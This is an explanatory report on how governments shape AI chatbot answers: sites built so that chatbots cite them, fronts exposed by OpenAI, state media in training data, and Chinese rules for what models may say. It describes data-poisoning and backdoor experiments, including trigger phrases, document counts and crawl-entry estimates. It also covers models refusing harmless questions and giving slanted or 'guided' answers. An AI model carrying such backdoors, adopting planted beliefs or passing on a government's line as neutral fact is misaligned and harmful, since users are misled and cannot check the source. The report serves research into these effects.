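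Drop Site News had more success in July, when it asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The outlet reports that Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites.

These results may be compatible, because the failed attempts used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while the citations came from Perplexity and Copilot. Copilot also produced nearly all the Pravda links in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. One chatbot can therefore cite a site that another doesn't. The later test may also have found more citations because the sites had been online longer.

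A second Israeli project produced similarly mixed results. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank, began publishing on 6 August 2026 and had more than 100 reports online in just over a week, none with a named author. An advertising firm, Piro, created the institute for the Israeli government, as a small notice at the bottom of the page discloses. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* found that Piro's website advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". The reports use footnotes and a neutral tone, and they sometimes contradict the Israeli government. For example, the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has blamed antisemitism on foreign funding of universities, which one report describes as a weak explanation.

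Piro says its tests showed ChatGPT and other models drawing on the institute's articles. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) reports that the left-wing British outlet Novara Media ran similar tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity and found no sign of the articles. But the *Jerusalem Post* found that Perplexity relied heavily on the institute when asked, "Is the IDF the most moral army?", which is almost exactly the title of one of the institute's reports. A site with a hundred likely questions as headlines has a good chance of matching some that people ask.

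Even a citation doesn't prove that a page changed the answer, because the chatbot might have said the same thing using other sources. Checking this would require asking the same question many times with the site available and many times with it blocked, which none of these tests did. The experts who told Drop Site News that the campaign was working had reviewed the outlet's chatbot tests and its analysis of training data. These are evidence that the sites reach AI systems, but not that anyone's opinion changed.

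Opinion polls don't show whether the campaign worked either. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60 per cent of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The campaign did not reverse the trend, but the war in Gaza and the war with Iran could easily have outweighed any effect it had.

### Public registration and the chatbot's user

Parscale rejects any comparison with covert propaganda, because his filings are public and every site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes its material on behalf of the State of Israel. His operation does differ from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which hides its purpose from everyone, because anyone who opens Allyvia and scrolls to the bottom can see who paid for it. Reporters also learned of Israel's plan within weeks from a document the firm itself had filed.

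The chatbot's user may see none of this. The registration law dates from 1938 and assumes that people see the labelled material itself, but a chatbot can easily omit the notice when it uses text from the page. Someone who asks about military cooperation and gets "Yes", with a link to Allyvia, knows no more about the source than someone whose chatbot cites Prigozhin's foundation. Both names suggest an independent organisation.

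A user who follows the link to Allyvia can find the sponsor in a notice at the foot of the page, while the link to the foundation's site leads to more claims about human rights. The foundation is therefore a clear case of a hidden origin. The Israeli sites are a borderline case, assuming readers look for the notice, which many won't.

Registration also gives AI developers information that their chatbots could pass on to users. When Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of Parscale's sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the connection with Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test was easy, however, because the question named the site, and most users will see Paxpoint only as a link under an answer about something else.

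Sanctions lists are also public, so developers could do much the same with the foundation, but not with a front organisation that nobody has exposed.

### A research centre in Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one such front, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on Indians living in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. According to OpenAI, people in Russia appeared to control it through an invented person called Mia Clark. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that they used that name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work.

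The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the material seemed to be the employees' own research rather than AI-generated text. The centre's authority came from these people, and their good faith was useful to the operators, as Jakob Segal's had been to the KGB.

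In this operation, the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and also to translate and edit. To a lesser extent, they used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. There is no public evidence that the operators wanted chatbots to cite the centre, and people who read its articles were not relying on a chatbot's word.

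Russian propagandists may have paid for honest research about India so that they would have a respectable organisation to back a political claim later. This is a guess, but it has a precedent in a 2020 operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. OpenAI compared the centre to that operation.

OpenAI did not attribute the centre to a particular organisation, but it found possible connections to Politology, a network that grew out of Prigozhin's operations. The centre's operators had claimed credit for some of Politology's known work, including a false story that Argentina's president bought Cartier collars for his dogs, but they had also claimed credit for things they had not done.

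For the same reason, OpenAI warned against believing the operators' own account of their success. But it gave the whole operation the second-highest of six ratings for reach, the first time it had rated a campaign so highly. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes this rating to a hoax in Peru, not to the centre. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about the event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The centre's own influence is unknown.

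OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and got almost 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments drew little attention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed, where those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. A chatbot that later cited one of the Iranian articles would link to a genuine publication, so even a user who checked the outlet would find nothing wrong.

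Some fronts are much easier to detect than the Social Research Center. The International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community in Israel that OpenAI linked to Russia in August, listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and much of the research on its site appeared to be copied. An email to any of the three would have exposed the institute, whereas an email to a researcher at the Social Research Center would have reached a real person who believed the work was legitimate. The centre was exposed partly because its operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their boss.

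## State media in the text that models are trained on

When a chatbot cites a front organisation, it usually gives a link that a careful user could follow. State text can also reach an answer through the model's training data, which leaves the user no link to check. The best evidence of this comes from six connected studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The researchers argue that governments that tightly control their own press have already changed what commercial chatbots say, apparently without trying to.

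### State wording in Chinese web pages

Five of the six studies are about China, where researchers can trace some propaganda word by word. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as news. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

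They then looked for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set made from Common Crawl. They broke each text into runs of five words and used cosine similarity to measure how many runs two documents shared. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs contained text copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

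About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword.

When the researchers searched for state media's wording and Chinese Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state text was about 12 times as common. They also note that the matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one, but that comparison is less fair because it sets wording found anywhere on the web against the pages of a single site.

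Only 12 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matched pages shared only some passages with the state articles. The researchers think this is mainly because official phrases have become the standard way to write about politics across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every government site would still let most of this text through, and much of it has no visible link to the state by the time a model trains on it.

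A match doesn't prove that a page is propaganda, since a company might quote a party slogan in a routine notice. CulturaX is also not the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers keep that data secret.

### What commercial models have memorised

The second study looked for traces of state text in the commercial models themselves. A model can sometimes complete a passage that appeared often in its training data. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of characters they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the length of the longer ending.

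Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, and did at least as well on these as on the ordinary phrases. The rates are low because models can reproduce very little of what they train on, about 1 per cent in an earlier estimate for the model GPT-J. The researchers picked the phrases most likely to be memorised, so the result doesn't mean a model has memorised up to a tenth of China's state media.

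A slogan such as "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" appears on so many sites that a model's ability to complete it doesn't reveal where the model learned it. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and found that models could reproduce some of those too. This is good evidence that scripted text was in the training data. It doesn't show that the text affected how the models answer political questions, because a model that can complete a party slogan may still answer questions about the party critically.

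### Training a model on scripted news

To test for an effect, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves, so they chose a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, whose training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news covering similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages with the matched documents removed. After training each copy on up to 64,000 documents, they trained all three to answer questions using the same English-language data. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 trained on no extra Chinese text. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

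After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. A slightly warmer answer counts the same as a reversal in that figure, but some answers did reverse. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China "is a democratic country".

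All three sets of documents, including the ordinary web pages, made the answers more favourable. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese web text in general, which reflects censorship and perhaps also sincere patriotism. But the scripted articles had a stronger effect than the other state-controlled news on similar events, so the scripts themselves seem to add to it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 received the Chinese articles late in its training, and recent documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution for this reason. In a commercial model's training data, the scripted articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. The team got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but only the companies that make ChatGPT and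 Claude could run the test on those models.

The effect was strongest when the researchers asked their questions in Chinese. It was weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which share fewer written characters with Chinese. The researchers could therefore test commercial models from the outside. If state media had influenced these models in the same way, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

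### The same question in two languages

In November 2023 the team asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that raters could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which was the original. For questions about China, nine research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

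The researchers then used AI models as judges to test more systems. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was judged more favourable to China in 69 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. If answers in Chinese were simply more polite about governments, the answers about Britain and the United States should have been more favourable too.

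A fifth study repeated the test with questions from real people. It used 822 Chinese-language requests that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. About half of the political requests in a sample of the ChatGPT conversations were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. If a user hands in such an essay, the government's wording appears under the user's name. The study shows that realistic requests produce the slant, but it did not measure how many people receive slanted answers or believe them.

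NewsGuard found a similar gap when it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. The chatbots repeated more of the claims in Mandarin than in English, which the company attributes to state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. Several of these chatbots search the web, so the result could come from retrieval as well as training.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

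If control of the press causes the slant, the slant should also appear outside China. The sixth study covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland. Each has at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language, so one government's press rules affect most of what people write in that language. The team asked roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

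The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the national language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference, or answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each language and did not find the same pattern, so answers in these languages are not more favourable to every government.

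This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from other countries in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online. Their citizens may praise the government out of fear or conviction without anyone scripting them. Fear of punishment is a form of control, but it works differently from the scripted articles in the Llama experiment.

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive", and their case depends on how the studies fit together. State-influenced text is present in public training data, commercial models can complete parts of it, training on it changed one model's answers, and commercial models show the change expected from that experiment. Nobody has trained a commercial model without state-influenced text for comparison. Together, the studies are strong evidence that control of the press affects chatbots, but they don't show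 how much of the effect comes from scripts and how much from censorship or ordinary opinion.

State media can influence AI models without a plan to do so, and the researchers report no evidence of one so far, although they expect governments to try. Their smaller study of national vaccination schedules suggests that public health agencies can influence models in much the same way. Any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text in a language with few other sources could have this effect.

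### English as a baseline and AI as a judge

Comparing a model's answers in two languages shows that they differ, but not which is closer to the truth. The raters would have chosen the Chinese answer just as often whether English-language pages about China were accurate or harsher than the facts justify. To check whether the result depended on English, the team repeated part of the 37-country study with Spanish and Chinese as the comparison languages. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. A quirk of English is therefore an unlikely explanation, but none of the three languages is a neutral baseline.

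A model can also be strongly slanted even when its answers differ little between languages. In the team's *Model Audit*, a later test of newer systems, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers were already so favourable that there was little room for a difference. In English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own term. Of the models the team compared, it was the most pro-China in both languages. Chinese law also places political duties on AI developers, so training data may not be the main cause.

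Using AI models as judges creates another problem, because a judge trained on much the same text as the model it is judging might rate a slanted official phrase as neutral. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. The human ratings of GPT-3.5 ease this concern. The researchers also used human labels to correct the AI judges' scores in the China audit, and the results barely changed. They didn't apply this correction to the 37 countries, where they relied on swapping one AI judge for another.

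### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The team therefore repeated the main tests on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model's answers were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

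The link with press freedom also held across the 37 countries and China. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This figure is based on country averages, so it doesn't mean that press freedom can predict a particular answer.

*Cross-National Audit* used a panel of six AI judges to score most of the models in the new tests, which makes the result less dependent on any one judge. It also excluded any question that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed 2.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's questions but a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Refusing to discuss a leader can itself be a political choice by the developer, so the scores for DeepSeek describe only part of its behaviour.

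Newer models also completed more of the state phrases than older ones, but some of the increase may come from changes in the test. In *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment, allowed them 256 tokens instead of 64, and searched the whole output for the best match instead of only the beginning. They rescored the old models' answers the same way, but those answers were shorter and so had fewer chances to match. This problem doesn't affect comparisons within the same model, where models still completed state phrases more often than ordinary ones.

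### Independent publishers leave the crawls

Waight and colleagues searched for state wording wherever it appeared. Li and colleagues instead counted pages from state outlets' own websites in FineWeb, the filtered collection of web crawls, and its multilingual companion. Their October 2026 dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles by state-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters from 136 countries.

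In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, all state media, controlled or not, fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all pages. Controlled outlets' share of all pages therefore rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent.

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
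| Independent public outlets | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supply only slightly more of the English web crawls than they did in 2013, while independent public media have almost vanished from them. The two main changes came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady, and around 2024, when independent pages fell several-fold while controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall in independent pages to publishers blocking web crawlers. When many independent publishers do this, a larger share of the remaining news comes from governments that want their articles copied, without any government having to plan it.

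The classification of American outlets also affects the figures. In 2025 the monitoring project that supplies the dataset's labels moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. The dataset applies the 2025 labels to every year, so 58 per cent of the 15.7 million American pages count as controlled. That is about 9.2 million pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With labels from 2022, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent, so the reclassification raises the levels but doesn't explain the trend.

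State media makes up a tiny share of the crawls, but most web pages have nothing to do with politics. Li and colleagues say that its share of news pages alone would be more useful, but they did not calculate it. The crawls also can't show what AI companies obtain in other ways, such as by paying publishers for their archives.

State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8 per cent of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, and controlled outlets account for more than half of that share in each language. Independent public broadcasters supply 7.7 per cent of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, so a large share isn't always a sign of propaganda. In Chinese, state media supply only 0.2 per cent of the pages, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. This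 is probably in part because counting outlets' own websites misses the state wording that others repeat.

### Who owns a disputed territory

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media. They asked 720 questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim each one. The four models included GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1. In one setup, a model asked in Russian would see only Russian state articles. In another, it would see articles from every country with a claim.

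The researchers measured bias by checking how often the models named the same owner as Wikipedia. If they did so 80 per cent of the time in the language of the country that controls a territory, and 40 per cent of the time in its rivals' languages, the bias would be (80 − 40) / 40, or 100 per cent. When a question was in a country's language and the models retrieved only that country's English-language articles, the bias rose above 100 per cent for Llama and another small model, Command-R. Articles in the country's own language had less effect. The English articles, which governments write for foreigners, may be more one-sided, or the models may adopt claims more readily from English text, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

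When the models were given articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia less often, so mixing rival governments' propaganda doesn't produce a reliable account. The test shows what can happen when a model retrieves only state media, which is more extreme than an ordinary web search. The models are old, and the team has not yet repeated the experiment with newer ones.

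### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

To influence training data deliberately, a state would first have to get its pages into web crawls. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's settings, which allow crawling and provide a list of pages to copy.

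A single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if one crawl included all 40,000 pages, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that they will "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russia. This is possible for obscure subjects that few other sites cover, but DFRLab could not test it because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

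DFRLab found a Russian article that the model had memorised. In January 2023 the state broadcaster RT published a story promoting the false claim that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl copied it at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. They used the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to answer questions, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot built on it would endorse the story.

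Two covert operations left fewer traces. One was Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that ran a site called Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the text that DFRLab tried. DFRLab concludes that the pages may never have reached the model's training data. That is plausible, since Meta filters what it collects, but the model may instead have trained on the pages without memorising them.

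The other operation, Glassbridge, is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its web pages load their articles with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the pages DFRLab checked in the archive were empty, apparently an unintended result of the sites' design. But press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and the model could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

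The clearest case of memorised Russian propaganda in DFRLab's audit is an article that RT wrote for human readers and published under its own name, so it is not evidence of an attempt to manipulate AI.

### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. Warnings about deliberate manipulation often cite this finding, and DFRLab describes that number as enough to "compromise the answers" of very large models. The experiment was much narrower, using models trained with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was less than a thirtieth the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

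Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise, which security researchers call a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned text made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

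The attacker needed roughly the same number of documents however large the model and its training data were. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also found that further training on clean text could weaken that backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they describe their examples as a "narrow subset of backdoors".

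A false belief is harder to plant than a response to a made-up trigger phrase, because other pages contradict it. No ordinary page shows what should follow the trigger phrase, so adding clean text does little to dilute that attack. But many pages say that the United States did not run biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and more training data would probably include more of them. A propagandist also needs the false claim to appear in answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger phrase.

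*Believe It or Not* (2025) further trained models on synthetic documents that presented a false fact as true. The models typically began to treat the fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. The 6,400 scripted articles that shifted Llama 2's answers fall within the same range. In both experiments, the researchers chose exactly what the model saw at the end of its training, which an outsider who publishes on the web can't do.

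An outsider also needs crawlers to pick up the text and filters to let it through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and estimates that 0.13 per cent of attempts would end up in a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts, which an attacker could make with automated commenting. Getting 2,000 to 10,000 documents in would take about 1.5 to 7.7 million attempts. These numbers are rough, because a comment is usually shorter than the documents used to plant false facts, and nobody has shown that the same number of documents would work when mixed into a full training set.

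A determined state might be able to post that many comments, but there is no public evidence that one has changed a commercial model's beliefs this way. A government that controls its country's newspapers has less need to try. Waight and colleagues used more than half a million scripted articles, and the Chinese authorities wrote the scripts for newspaper readers in China.

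## Chinese models and the rules on what they may say

The Chinese government can also influence AI models more directly, because it regulates the companies that make them. Since August 2023, anyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to keep its answers within political limits set by the state. Many people abroad now use Chinese models, sometimes inside products that carry another company's name.

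### What the law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the Communist Party's twelve "core socialist values", which include patriotism, harmony and democracy. The article bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. It also bans obscenity and ethnic hatred, and other articles protect privacy and intellectual property, so parts of the Measures resemble AI rules elsewhere.

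Article 7 requires developers to use training data and base models from "lawful sources" and to work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

The filing seems to work as an approval, though the text does not mention one. *Guided Intelligence*, a February 2026 study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, a US-based research group, describes the process. Before launch, a company gives the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, its rules for labelling data, its test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The regulator's staff reportedly test the model as well. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to CEIAS,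 a Slovak think tank that studies Asia.

The regulator does not publish its criteria, but in 2025 a standards committee under its authority released sample questions for testing models. They include how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, listed under separatism, and how artists display controversial works in public, listed under subversion. The only question about biological weapons is how to accuse a country of developing them "without specific evidence". China did something similar to the United States in 1952. Western safety tests focus more on whether a model will explain how to make such weapons.

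The rules do not cover models that a company only researches or only offers abroad. This exempts few well-known models, because Chinese developers mostly export models they have also filed at home, or adapted versions of them.

### Data, adjustment and filters

The rules can affect a model before training, through the choice of training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes the regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which says that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict standards for crawling the web. Even a developer who ignored the rules would find little Chinese text about some protests, because censors have been deleting such material for decades.

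The next opportunity to shape what a model says is post-training. A model that repeatedly gets low ratings for criticising the party will learn to avoid doing so. Article 8 requires companies to train their data labellers, give them detailed rules that comply with the Measures, and check their work. If a model still produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, correct the model with further training and report the matter.

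A company can also put a filter around the finished model. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking about Xinjiang, where human rights groups have documented mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. On the website of its developer, Moonshot AI, the model began an answer from foreign sources, then broke off and displayed a refusal. Baidu's Ernie Bot responds to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the whole conversation then disappears from the user's history. Such controls can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

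Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so the researchers could also run the model without the website's filter or web access. This version kept closer to the government's line, including on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, where the website's version gave balanced answers and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. The slant therefore remained without the filter, and web access probably reduced it. A developer who connected Kimi to different sources might get different answers.

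### Refusal and guidance

When Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017, none gave any information. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* quotes one chatbot as saying, "Let's change the subject." Such a refusal shows the user that something is missing, and a user outside China can look elsewhere.

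The Communist Party also practises what it calls "public opinion guidance", which means shaping opinion by selecting and framing information. An AI answer shaped this way can be fluent and mostly accurate, and the user may not notice that anything is missing.

One question that NewsGuard put to 15 chatbots shows the difference this makes. In April 2025 Chinese coast guard officers displayed a flag on Sandy Cay, a disputed reef near the Philippines, and pro-China sources claimed that China had seized it. Independent experts and Philippine officials said the gesture was symbolic. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, compare the chatbots' answers to the question of whether China had seized the reef:

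- Alibaba's Qwen answered that China had held sovereignty over the islands "since ancient times" and accused the Philippines of illegal occupation.
- Pi, an American chatbot, mentioned reports of Chinese control, the Philippine denial and the long dispute between the two countries.
- Meta AI, also American, answered, "Yes, China seized the disputed Sandy Cay reef".

Meta AI got the event wrong but described the reef as disputed. Qwen presented China's legal claim to the reef as settled history, and the other four Chinese chatbots also called the reef Chinese territory without giving the Philippine position. An audit that checked only for the false report of a seizure could rate Meta AI's answer worse than Qwen's.

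NewsGuard counted framing separately from false claims. The five Chinese chatbots repeated false claims in 40 per cent of their English answers, but 51 per cent of the answers advanced the Chinese government's position. Western chatbots received only two of the ten questions, so there is no comparable figure for them.

Colville and colleagues divide guidance into "hard" and "soft" propaganda. Hard propaganda is short and full of official slogans, so it is easy to recognise. Soft propaganda looks like any other chatbot answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure, saying that it should avoid unverified details. It then praised the government's swift response.

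The researchers also tried to find out whether developers had trained models to do this. They wrote the opening of a Qwen model's private reasoning, in which the model recalled its training on what to say about China and began a numbered list. The model continued with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. This is limited evidence of such training. The opening already assumed that the rules existed, and a language model continues text in a plausible way, so a model without the training might have produced a similar list.

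### Products built on Chinese models

Many Chinese developers release their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In the first half of 2025, 39 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, were based on Qwen. The licences often do not require developers to disclose which model they adapted, so people can use a Chinese model without knowing it.

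Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of guidance. One of the foreign companies was Abeja, a Japanese company that has Google among its backers and government grants to develop new AI models. When the researchers asked its Qwen-based model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese. In one answer, it said that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When they asked about a group of islands that Japan controls, using only the Japanese name, "Senkaku", the model acknowledged Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, "Diaoyu", it claimed that the islands had always belonged to China.

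NurAI is a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that gives advice in line with Islamic law. Zetrix AI, a company that runs online services for the Malaysian government, built it on DeepSeek's V3 model with help from DeepSeek's staff. When researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When they mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Zetrix's adjustments had apparently hidden DeepSeek's political training without removing it.

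In Malay, NurAI objected to a question about supporting democracy in Taiwan on the grounds that it conflicted with an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. The principle that Taiwan belongs to China is a Chinese government position and has no basis in Islamic law. This is a clear case of laundering, because the user receives a government's territorial claim as religious advice. But the slant may not come entirely from DeepSeek. Malaysia's government has diplomatic relations with Beijing rather than Taiwan, and NurAI's answers follow local politics on other subjects, such as gay rights.

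Products built on Chinese models can also reflect other governments' sensitivities. Researchers asked a Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates about abuses in prisons that the country ran in Yemen. The model gave the facts in English but called the same information unreliable in Arabic.

The study is qualitative. The researchers chose revealing questions and repeated them up to three times when an answer seemed doubtful, so they can show that guidance occurs but not how often. "None wholly free" is a strict standard, since a model fails it with a single guided answer. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works to protect the country from foreign influence campaigns, funded the study. The researchers take sole responsibility for its contents, but the agency has an interest in the threat they describe.

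### How often it happens

In the peer-reviewed study that quoted the regulator, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly versions from 2023, and repeated each question up to 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

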